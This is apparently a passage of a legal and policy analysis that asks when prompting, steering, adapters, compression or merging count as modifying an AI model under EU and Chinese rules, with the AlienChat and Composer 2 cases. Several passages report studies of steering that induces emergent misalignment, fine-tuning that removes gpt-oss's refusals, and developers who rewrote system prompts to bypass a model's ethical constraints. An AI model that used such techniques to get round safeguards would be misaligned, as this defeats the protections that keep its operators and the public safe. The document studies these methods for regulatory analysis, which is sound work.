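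*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested steering vectors derived from one narrow task. On a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, a vector derived from insecure code increased harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety tests, while the unsteered model gave almost none. Overall, the steered model gave more harmful answers than a version fine-tuned on the same code. The severity varied with the model, the layer and the strength of the steering. As the strength increased, harmful answers became more common, then rarer as the text began to break down. The same vector can therefore have very different effects depending on how it is applied.

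One explanation for such large effects is that a small change only has to amplify patterns the model already learned in its original training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that separately trained misaligned models shift their activations in nearly the same direction. Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely.

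Prompts can have a similar effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Afonin and colleagues in which examples in a prompt, without any training, produced misaligned answers at rates of 2% to 17%. Examples about medicine and security had this effect, but examples of insecure code did not. A legal test that exempts prompts because they don't change the parameters would not cover such cases.

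### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning on the same tasks

The bank could choose any of its four methods, so it matters how well each achieves the same goal. Ostermann and colleagues note that researchers have rarely compared steering directly with fine-tuning. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did so in *AxBench*, a test in which a model must include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary requests. They used 500 concepts and two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

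A second language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the request (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and an answer with 0 points in even one category scores 0 overall. A method therefore can't do well by mentioning the bridge in replies that ignore the question.

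Prompting had the best average score, at 0.89. LoRA scored 0.62, and the best steering method, which learns its vector through training, scored 0.54. Steering with the difference between two averages, the method the bank uses, scored only 0.24. With every steering method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant. Prompting worked best in this test even though it changes the least inside the model, so a regulator who assumed that a system prompt is a weaker intervention than an adapter would have been wrong on average.

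Newer steering methods have narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, show that steering with individual features works almost as well as LoRA on the same test if researchers choose the features more carefully. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) introduces a method that varies steering strength from token to token. The method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench, though prompting remains better for complicated instructions.

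A method that scores higher on AxBench can still make the model worse in other ways. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and also measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse. No steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects. On the larger model, the token-by-token method raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 but lowered performance on eleven other measures by an average of 12% of their range.

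Yang and colleagues also repeated part of the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish after preparing each method in English. The table gives their results for three of the methods on the smaller model, as changes from the unaltered model on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept score, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of fluency, other languages |
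|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA adapter | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Steering by difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Simple steering had about the same intended effect in the other languages as in English, but its side effects more than doubled. A bank that tested its steering vector only in English could therefore miss most of the damage to answers for its Spanish-speaking customers. The bank's results might differ, because caution about investments is a different kind of target from mentioning a bridge, and its model is not one of the two that Yang and colleagues tested.

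Steering can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to its target. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tested five steering methods on three families of models. Social behaviours got worse by up to 76%, and steering meant to affect false statements shifted some models' political views. The pattern differed from model to model. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviours in three models and reports that side effects were widespread and often lopsided. Steering one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering the second weakened the first. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of such effects. The paper also presents a method that predicts many side effects, so a company may be able to decide which behaviours to test before it uses a vector.

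Steering does better on some tasks. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can judge an argument's logic without being swayed by how believable its conclusion is. On English questions, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 95 with steering, 99 after fine-tuning and 82 when prompted to reason step by step. The same steering sharply reduced performance on questions of fact, because it suppressed information about what the words meant.

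*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes attempts to repair a misaligned model that handles images and text. Here too, fine-tuning worked better than steering, though neither removed the misalignment completely. Steering lowered the model's misalignment score from 71 to 50, and fine-tuning on harmless data lowered it to 41.

### Gains in capability

A small change can also make a model better at a task. In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a way to compare such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Suppose a model trained with compute C performs better on a test after someone improves it. They estimate the compute C′ that the developer would have needed to reach the same score through more of the original training. The compute-equivalent gain is then

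gain = C′ / C

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original |
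|---|---|---|
| A few worked examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.3% |
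| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, more than 67 on mathematics | About 10% |

All of these changes fell far below the European Commission's threshold of a third of the original training compute. Two of them used no training, though they made the model more expensive to run. Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains from other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single figure. A gain of 20 on a few tests does not make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute, because extra training usually helps with many more tasks. The models in the study are now old, so the figures are better evidence that small changes can matter than of how much they matter today.

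More recent work has reduced the number of trained parameters almost to zero. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning on a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters. By training 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, they raised its score on a test of school mathematics from 76% to 91%. Part of that gain may reflect how they measured the starting point, since another table in the paper gives the untrained model 88% on the same test. A broader comparison across six tests, most of them harder, is more convincing:

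| Parameters trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

Training 196 parameters achieved 87% of the improvement from training all the model's parameters. The method worked much less well when Morris and colleagues trained the model to imitate written solutions instead of rewarding it for correct answers. They note that the Qwen models' original training data may have included similar problems, which would make the improvement easier to achieve.

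Training 13 parameters takes nearly as much compute as training 100,000, because most of the compute is used to run the whole model. A legal test that counts changed parameters can therefore rank two changes differently from one that counts compute. For the school mathematics test, Morris and colleagues went through about 7,500 problems three times, generating four answers per problem each time, or about 90,000 answers in all. If an answer averages 300 tokens, generating the answers and learning from them takes roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP.

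The benefit of a given amount of compute also depends on when a developer uses it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested ways of dividing fixed compute budgets between original training and reinforcement learning. Using most of the compute for original training gave the best results with small budgets, but a larger share for reinforcement learning worked better as budgets grew. The largest model tested had only 680 million parameters, so the exact proportions may not hold for commercial models.

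An expensive change may add little to what is already available. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how dangerous a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars could make OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Before OpenAI released the model in August 2025, the researchers fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Its scores on many biology tests rose substantially, partly because it answered questions that the released version declined.

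Even so, the altered model remained below OpenAI's closed model o3 overall and was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety group concluded that the altered model had not reached the "High" capability level in either field. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

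Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing open-weight models in the same way, so they may have overestimated their own model's lead. The size of the effect also depends on the comparison, since fine-tuning changed gpt-oss considerably from the version OpenAI released but added little to what an attacker could already do with other models.

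## Tests based on which part of the model was changed

If the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, a regulator could instead look at which part of the model was changed. The simplest test is whether the model's own parameters changed. Anyone who changes them has modified the model, and anyone else has only used or configured it. Writing a system prompt then counts as configuration and full fine-tuning as modification, which matches how most engineers use the words. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, similarly defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing it to additional data.

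An inspector can apply the test by comparing stored numbers, without running experiments or judging how cautious a chatbot's answers are. But people first have to agree on which numbers belong to the model. The bank's LoRA adapter adds 8.4 million parameters and leaves the downloaded ones unchanged, so an inspector will find a change only if the adapter counts as part of the model.

### What belongs to the model

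In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Yuanyuan Sun and colleagues propose a definition that would settle this. They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. Definitions of AI systems and related terms appeared 83 times, but those of AI models only 43 times. Most of the official definitions go back to documents from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

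The OECD has changed its own account over time. In 2019 it described a model as a representation of a system's surroundings, such as a robot might use to predict what will happen if it moves. By 2024 it also called a model a "core component" of a system, used to produce outputs from inputs. A language model is not obviously a representation of anything, especially after fine-tuning, so Sun and colleagues build on the newer description. The OECD adds that a model's parameters change while developers build it and usually stay fixed after deployment. From these remarks, Sun and colleagues derive three criteria for deciding whether something is part of a model:

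- It is a core component, which means that the system needs it to produce outputs and that it isn't just a passing state of the computation.
- It has parameters that change during the build phase, which for today's models means training.
- Those parameters usually remain fixed after deployment.

The table shows how they apply the criteria to a chatbot.

| Element | Part of the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
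| Weights and biases | Yes | Training sets them, and they usually stay fixed |
| Activations | No | They are temporary results of the computation |
| System prompt | No | It is an input and contains no parameters |
| Retrieval | No | It is a technique; its database can belong to the system but holds data, not parameters |
| Temperature | No | It is a setting that can change after deployment |
| Input and output filters | Sometimes | Some filters are fixed rules, while others contain trained parameters |
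| LoRA adapter | Yes | It consists of trained parameters that usually stay fixed |

Sun and colleagues then reduce the criteria to two. A part of the model must be a component of the system, and it must consist of trained parameters. They add the architecture because parameters can't produce anything without instructions for using them. They define architecture as the exact operations and connections in the computation, not a general type of design. Their final definition of a model is "trained parameters and their architecture". A system consists of one or more models, an interface, and the configuration that connects them with any other components.

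They are not entirely consistent about filters. In the table, a trained filter can be part of the model, but elsewhere they call output filters system components without making an exception for trained ones. Another of their rules can resolve this. Several trained parts form one model if they work together to produce an output and can't do so separately. An adapter meets this condition because it is useless without the base model. A trained filter that reads finished answers can work alone, so it is easier to regard it as a second model within the same system. On that view, a company that removes the original developer's filter has not modified the language model, even if the filter was the main protection against harmful answers.

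The boundary also affects who can comply with an order. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, partly because of the personal data OpenAI used in training. OpenAI restored the service after giving users more information and more control over their data, but did not say publicly whether it had removed personal data from earlier training. Sun and colleagues assign training data to the model and documents retrieved at run time to the system. If a separate company had run the chatbot, it could have changed the interface and the retrieved documents but not what the model had learned.

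### Steering vectors and biases

The definition is harder to apply to steering vectors, which Sun and colleagues don't discuss. Activations are temporary results that lie outside the model, but the bank stores the vector it calculated from them, as the difference between two averages, and uses it unchanged for every answer. The vector falls outside the definition only because no training program adjusted it.

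A vector produced by reinforcement learning, like those of Sinii and colleagues, does consist of trained parameters. Suppose two banks each add a vector of 4,096 numbers at the same layer with the same code, but one trained its vector and the other made its vector by averaging activations. Under the definition, only the bank that trained its vector has changed the model. This result depends heavily on the word "trained". The OECD's 2019 description allowed for models that people build from expert knowledge as well as from data, which could cover an averaged vector too. Sun and colleagues themselves mention a definition of parameters as numbers that training can change, which would cover both banks' vectors.

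The meaning of "architecture" is also unclear. If it includes every operation in the computation, software that adds a vector after layer 16 arguably inserts a new operation, and a regulator could find that the bank had changed the model's architecture. The regulator could equally treat the steering code as surrounding software, like the code that sends the model a prompt. Sun and colleagues similarly leave open whether someone creates a new model by replacing its activation function, a formula applied to the results within a layer, without changing the weights.

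The answer is clearer if the bank saves the vector as a bias. If the model already has biases at that layer, the bank changes their trained values. Llama 3.1 has none there, so the bank adds a bias and changes the description of the architecture. The model has changed in both cases, even though the 4,096 numbers come from subtraction, not training. Customers get the same answers as they would from run-time steering, because a fixed vector and a bias compute the same function.

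### Merged and compressed models

Merging creates the opposite difficulty. When an engineer averages the weights of two models, the new values are calculated, not learned in a training run. Read literally, "trained parameters" would exclude almost everything in the merged file, although the file contains a working language model. A sensible reader would therefore count numbers calculated from trained parameters as trained. But activations are also calculated from trained parameters, so this reading could make the bank's averaged steering vector part of the model. One could avoid this by counting calculated numbers only when they replace trained ones, as they do in a merged model.

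Compression changes a model's parameters substantially but is intended to have little effect on its behaviour. The most common method, quantisation, stores each parameter less precisely. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so quantising to four bits rounds each parameter to one of 16 levels. If neighbouring levels were 0.1 apart, parameters of 0.437 and 0.381 would both become 0.4. The bank's model has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. At four bits each, they take up about 4 gigabytes and fit on much cheaper hardware.

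Nearly every stored value changes, so the bank has modified the model under the simple test, even though it wants the answers to stay as close to the original as possible. Some software can round the parameters each time it loads the model, without changing the downloaded file. An inspector would then find billions of altered numbers in the computer's memory but no modification in the file.

Distillation also produces a smaller model, but it trains a new one, so there may be no original parameters left to compare. The result is clearly a model under Sun and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't determine whether anyone has modified the original model.

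### Adapters in separate files

Sun and colleagues count a LoRA adapter as part of the model, whether the bank merges it or keeps it in its own file, because it adjusts the model's parameters and nobody uses it alone. This avoids one odd result of the simple test, under which merging an adapter would turn configuration into modification even though the model's answers stay the same.

Separate adapters also make it unclear how many models a company is running. Huawei Ascend's *Multi-LoRA*, a page of documentation for Huawei's AI chips, describes a server that loads a base model and several adapters into memory in advance. Each request can name one adapter, which the software applies while computing the answer, or none. Two customers may therefore use different versions of the model on the same machine. A server with 20 adapters offers 21 models if the unaltered model and each adapted version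 count separately, but only one if we count base parameter files.

At least one court has treated adapters as separate objects. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a Chinese court ordered the deletion of infringing "Ultraman LoRA models", along with infringing pictures, in a case about the superhero Ultraman. This copyright remedy doesn't settle whether an adapter and its base model together form a new model under AI regulation.

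### When identical answers lead to different results

The table compares the simple test with Sun and colleagues' definition for the bank's four versions, a merged adapter and a compressed model.

| Change | Original parameter values | Model as Sun and colleagues define it | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Unchanged | Unchanged | More cautious |
| Averaged steering vector added at run time | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless the extra step counts as architecture | More cautious |
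| Same vector saved as a new bias | Unchanged | Changed | Same as run-time steering |
| LoRA adapter in a separate file | Unchanged | Changed | More cautious |
| Same adapter merged into the weights | Changed | Changed | Same as the separate adapter |
| Compression to four bits | Almost all changed | Changed | As little as possible |

A company can exploit these differences. If the law imposed duties for modifying a model but not for steering it, the bank could avoid those duties by keeping its vector in the software instead of saving it as a bias. This would have almost no drawback, because adding 4,096 numbers for each token takes very little time. A regulator would then treat two products differently although no customer could tell them apart.

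Sun and colleagues partly answer this objection. Their definition is meant to establish what the model is, and they "do not purport to resolve" when a change to it is substantial, but they argue that the first question has to be answered before the second. Hacker and Holweg, for example, class system prompts, retrieval and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial modifications, and larger fine-tuning and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) as substantial ones. In Sun and colleagues' view, such a list only moves the uncertainty to the word "substantial" and doesn't establish what is being modified.

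This reply works well for compression, because a regulator can accept that the bank changed the model and then decide that the change was too slight to create new duties. It doesn't help with run-time steering, because a regulator who finds that the bank did not change the model has no reason to ask whether a change was substantial. Rules about AI systems might still apply, but the duties of a general-purpose model provider would not.

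If a technical definition is too narrow for a law's purpose, Sun and colleagues recommend that legislators add a special provision instead of stretching the word "model". For instance, a law could cover anyone who makes a fixed alteration to a model's activations. Sun and colleagues also accept that legislators should revise or abandon the boundary if it stops matching real differences in who controls what. They expect their framework to remain useful for at least five to ten years, but a special provision is already needed to cover steering.

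### The AlienChat case

A Shanghai court convicted two app developers over the output of a model that someone else had trained. In 2023 they launched AlienChat, a paid companionship chatbot connected to an overseas language model. By April 2024 about 116,000 people had signed up and some 24,000 of them were paying. Cao (2026) reported in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* that these users had paid over 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000). Investigators randomly sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of the chats, or 29%, as obscene.

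In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months for producing obscene material for profit. The court found that they had "written and modified system prompts to bypass the ethical constraints" of the model, according to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). The court also cited evidence that the model would not have kept producing obscene content without the repeated changes to the prompts.

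Prosecutors originally charged the pair with disseminating obscene material. The court instead chose the offence of producing it, reasoning that China's rules on generative AI make service providers responsible for generated content as its producers. Zhang (2026) reports in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* that the prompts contained phrases such as "explicit sexual content is allowed". The developers' review process checked only the backgrounds of the chatbot's characters, not the conversations.

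According to press accounts of the judgment, the developers "trained" the AI to produce obscene content. They changed the model's instructions, not its parameters, so this was not training in the technical sense. Under the simple test they had only configured the model, but this did not protect them.

The defence argued that the foreign models already tended to produce explicit replies and that the developers had edited the prompts to make conversations livelier. One defendant's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, also pointed out that his side had not developed the base model. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected that the developers had at most helped users produce the content, while the users faced no charges.

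The appeal was largely about what had caused the obscene replies. Zhou asked for expert witnesses and for experiments to check whether the same prompts would necessarily lead to pornographic content. The Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court gave its final judgment on 3 December 2026. The Beijing News journalist 刘 (2026) reported in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* that the court changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit but left the sentences unchanged.

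Sun and colleagues, who wrote before the appeal ended, say their definitions would lead to the same conclusion as the first judgment, since the developers had changed the system's behaviour without modifying the model. This describes the facts reasonably, but the case only weakly supports the definitions, because the court applied criminal law on obscene material and did not have to decide what counted as part of the model. The court also relied on the developers' intentions and their failure to control the output, so the precedent poses little risk to a bank that writes a cautious system prompt.

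### Filing and registration in China

The AlienChat developers had also failed to carry out a security assessment or file their service with the authorities. China introduced these requirements in July 2023, in interim measures on generative AI services offered to the public. The law firm 汉坤 (2023), known in English as Han Kun, concluded that a company may be providing such a service even if it only calls another firm's model through an API or wraps it in its own product. It considered this likely for customer-service products too, even when their developer sells only to other businesses.

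The duty to file applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局), distinguishes a full filing, which requires a security assessment report, from registration, which doesn't. A service needs only to be registered if it directly calls an already filed model, through an API or by other means. The company must still submit other material, such as test questions and a list of blocked keywords.

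Local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, handle registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. By 30 June 2026 the totals had risen to 988 and 598.

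The official category depends on whether a service "directly" calls a filed model, and the Guangzhou guide doesn't explain whether a fine-tuned version qualifies. Sabio (2026) gives a more detailed interpretation in *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, written for AppInChina, a consultancy that sells help with the procedures. In his view, prompt templates and a new interface can be compatible with registration if the filed model stays the same. He considers a company more likely to need full filing if it fine-tunes the weights, uses LoRA to create a distinct model, or merges or distils models. He says retrieval needs closer analysis, and he advises companies to check with their local office.

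This is close to the boundary that Sun and colleagues draw between prompts and adapters. But Sabio adds that a company that runs an open-source model itself for public use will probably need a full filing as well, whether or not it changes the model. If the bank offered its chatbot in China and called a filed model through an API, it could probably add its system prompt and still use the lighter procedure. With a downloaded model, it would probably need a full filing for all four of its versions, and also if it left the model unchanged.

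## Tests based on the computing power used for the change

A regulator who measures the computing power spent on a change doesn't have to decide whether a steering vector or an adapter belongs to the model. The European Commission uses this approach for companies that modify somebody else's general-purpose AI model. Under its rule, none of the four versions makes the bank the provider of a new model.

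### The one-third rule

The rule comes from the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025. The AI Act itself sets no conditions for when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The Commission started from the Blue Guide, its general guide to EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. By analogy, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

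These properties are hard to measure, so the Commission added an "indicative criterion" based on training compute. It regards the modifier as the provider if

C(modification) > C(original) / 3

The Commission expects a change of this size to matter for each of a provider's duties. Authorities and companies that build on the model may need to know how it has changed, which justifies requiring technical documentation. The modifier has probably used a lot of new data, which justifies requiring a copyright policy and a public summary of training content. If the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission assumes that its developer could not reasonably have foreseen the effect of such a large change.

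Sometimes the modifier doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it. The Commission then replaces the threshold with a fixed figure:

- If the original model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

Under Recital 109 of the EU AI Act, a modifier whose change exceeds the computing-power threshold only has to document that change. The copyright policy and the public summary likewise need to cover only the new data. The recital also excludes people who develop or use models for non-professional or scientific research purposes.

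Models with systemic risk are an exception. If a company modifies one enough to become a provider, the Commission presumes that the modified model also carries systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission and take on the additional duties for such models.

### Calculating the bank's position

Suppose the bank replaces its 8-billion-parameter model with a larger one, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives

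C(original) ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The threshold is a third of this, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The bank trains its adapter on 5,000 answers of 400 tokens each, or 2 million tokens. This takes at most six operations per parameter per token, because the training program doesn't have to calculate updates for the original weights. To obtain the steering vector, the bank runs the model on 200 pairs of answers without training it. If each answer has 50 tokens, that is 20,000 tokens, at two operations per parameter per token. The last row of the table adds a much larger project for comparison.

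| Change | Tokens processed | Compute (FLOP) | How far below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None in training | 0 | No training compute at all |
| Steering vector added at run time | 20,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 750 million times |
| Same vector saved as a bias | 20,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 750 million times |
| LoRA adapter | 2 million | At most 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 million times |
| Full fine-tuning on a large data set | 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 50,000 times |

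The bank would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold by full fine-tuning. That is 12.5 billion answers of the same length, more customer conversations than any bank has.

The number of parameters cancels out when a company trains the whole model further:

C(modification) / C(original) = 6ND′ / 6ND = D′ / D

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the original training and D′ the number in the modification. For full fine-tuning, a company therefore exceeds the threshold if it used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. The Commission chose a relative threshold because a fixed one would treat large and small models differently, since training a large model on the same data takes more compute.

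The relative threshold removes this difference only between models trained on equal amounts of data. The Commission's annex describes one model with about 1.5 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens, and another with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion. If a company trained each model on 8 trillion more tokens, it would use 44% of the original compute in the first case and 22% in the second. The company would become a provider only in the first case, even though the second uses slightly more compute.

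The same amount of compute can exceed the threshold on a small model but not on a large one. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²² FLOP for reinforcement learning. This is half the original training compute of a small model that took 10²³ FLOP, so the company exceeds the threshold. For the bank's 70-billion-parameter model, it is only 0.8% of the original training compute, which is below the threshold. The company could therefore avoid a provider's duties by using the same amount of compute on a larger and more capable base model.

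### Which compute counts

For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. On a literal reading, the figure for run-time steering is zero, because no parameter changes. The figure for the saved bias is less clear, because the same calculation produces a number that the bank then stores in the model. Both figures are far below the threshold, so the bank gains nothing by keeping its vector in the software instead of saving it as a bias, though it might under a test based on the part changed.

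For models that may carry systemic risk, the measure is broader and covers all compute that contributed to their capabilities. This includes compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, even data the company discards. If a company generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. The company can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

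A developer that distils a smaller model from a larger one can also leave the larger model's training out of its compute figure. The distilled model may therefore have a low figure even though it learned from a model that took a great deal of computing power to train.

When models are merged, the Commission adds up the compute used to train all the combined weights. If an engineer averages two separately trained models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, enough for the merged model to be presumed to pose systemic risk. The guidelines leave open whether the second model's training also counts as compute used to modify the first. If it does, the modification is far above one third of the first model's training compute; otherwise it is far below, because averaging takes almost no compute.

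The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, and companies must document their assumptions. This is precise enough for the bank but not for a company near the threshold. If the estimates for the original training and the modification can each be wrong by 30%, a modification that used one third of the original computing power could be estimated at anywhere from about 18% to 62%.

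When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the training runs on the original developer's computers. The Commission decides case by case who has modified the model, and an important factor may be who controls the weights. A customer who doesn't control them might not count as a modifier, however much compute it pays for.

### The draft of April 2025

The Commission consulted the public on an earlier version of the rule. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed fixed thresholds for modifiers, regardless of how much computing power had been used to train the original model. A company would be presumed to be a provider if it used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for a modification. The threshold for the additional duties on systemic-risk models was about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

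Full fine-tuning of the bank's 70-billion-parameter model would reach the lower threshold at roughly 8 billion tokens. It reaches the final rule's threshold at 5 trillion, more than 600 times as many. The bank's four versions would have stayed below both thresholds, but some ambitious business projects would have crossed the lower one.

The draft also covered models just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the original training and the modification together exceeded that threshold, and the modifier knew or should have known how much compute the original training used, the modifier would have had to assess the systemic risk of the whole model. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would have assessed it before, because the original model had not been in the systemic-risk category.

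The final section on modifiers omits this condition, which leaves a gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company adds 1.5 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ is above the threshold, but the second company added only 17% of the original amount, so it is not a provider under the one-third rule. The original developer stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP, so it did not have to assess risks either. A company that adds more than a third becomes a provider, and the Act's general presumption about models above 10²⁵ FLOP can then apply to it.

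### Training by the original developer

The one-third rule applies only to companies other than the model's original provider. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, the first and usually longest stage of training, which gives the model its general abilities. It treats the results of any later changes made by the same provider, or on its behalf, as versions of the same model. Under the April draft, a provider's own changes could have created a distinct model if they exceeded the fixed thresholds.

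Suppose a developer uses 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train a model, sells it, and later uses another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning. The Commission still treats the result as the same model, even if the developer sells it under a new name. If an unrelated company did the same further training on the downloaded weights, it would become the provider of the modified model, even if its files were identical to the developer's.

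The difference is partly reasonable, because the original developer already has duties for the model and must keep its documentation up to date, whereas the other company would otherwise have none. The European Commission also explains in its answers to common questions that developers constantly make small changes to models after release, and that it doesn't yet know how to separate the relevant ones from the irrelevant ones. It therefore treats all of one provider's versions from the same pre-training run as one model "for now".

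Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties, and the Commission accepts that this extra time may also cover a version released today if it descends from such a model. Outsiders can't always tell from the product's name whether it does, because they may need unpublished details of the training. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, point out that this creates a difficulty for modifiers, because a company that substantially changes an older model may have duties now, while the original developer can wait until 2027 to produce its own documentation.

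### Composer 2

At least one commercial product appears to be well above the line. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that sells a programming tool, released Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software. Its announcement didn't mention that Composer 2 was based on another company's model. Users soon found out, and the Chinese developer Moonshot confirmed in a statement that the base was its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and that Cursor used it under an authorised commercial partnership. Willison (2026) reproduced the statement on his blog.

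Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of further training on Kimi K2.5, which the company chose partly by testing several candidate base models for coding knowledge. Cursor first continued pre-training on a large dataset made up mostly of code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The reinforcement learning phase could change all the model's parameters, unlike training an adapter.

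According to Dataconomy, Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said that about "1/4 of the compute spent on the final model came from the base". VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* also reports that the other three quarters came from Cursor's own training. Cursor therefore used about three times the compute spent on the base model, which is about nine times the one-third threshold.

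Robinson's figure is a rough public statement, and he may have counted compute differently from the Commission. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into producing attempted solutions, and it is debatable whether that compute "directly" contributes to parameter updates. Even so, Cursor would fall below the threshold only if less than a ninth of its own compute counted.

Composer 2 is therefore a strong candidate to count as a new model if Cursor offers it in the EU. Cursor could argue that it isn't a general-purpose model because the company trained it specifically for programming. The April draft gave this argument some support by using a model trained only on code as an example of one that might fall outside the definition. The final guidelines omit that example, and the argument is weaker for Composer 2 than for a code-only model anyway, because Composer 2 started from a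 general model.

The modified model might also fall into the systemic-risk category. If the base model accounts for a quarter of the total training compute, the total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP when the base took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Counting only those 32 billion, its training would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after about 13 trillion tokens, fewer than some much smaller models in the Commission's annex were trained on. If the total did exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, Cursor would have to provide risk assessments as well as documentation, unless it convinced the Commission that its model was not among the most capable.

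The AI Office's draft formula for estimating training compute used the number of parameters active for each token. The formula in the final guidelines uses the total number of parameters and applies only to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Applying it to Kimi K2.5, which is not dense, would make the estimate more than 30 times too high. For full fine-tuning, the ratio of the modification's compute to the original training compute would stay the same, because the error affects both equally.

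### Fixed thresholds in American law

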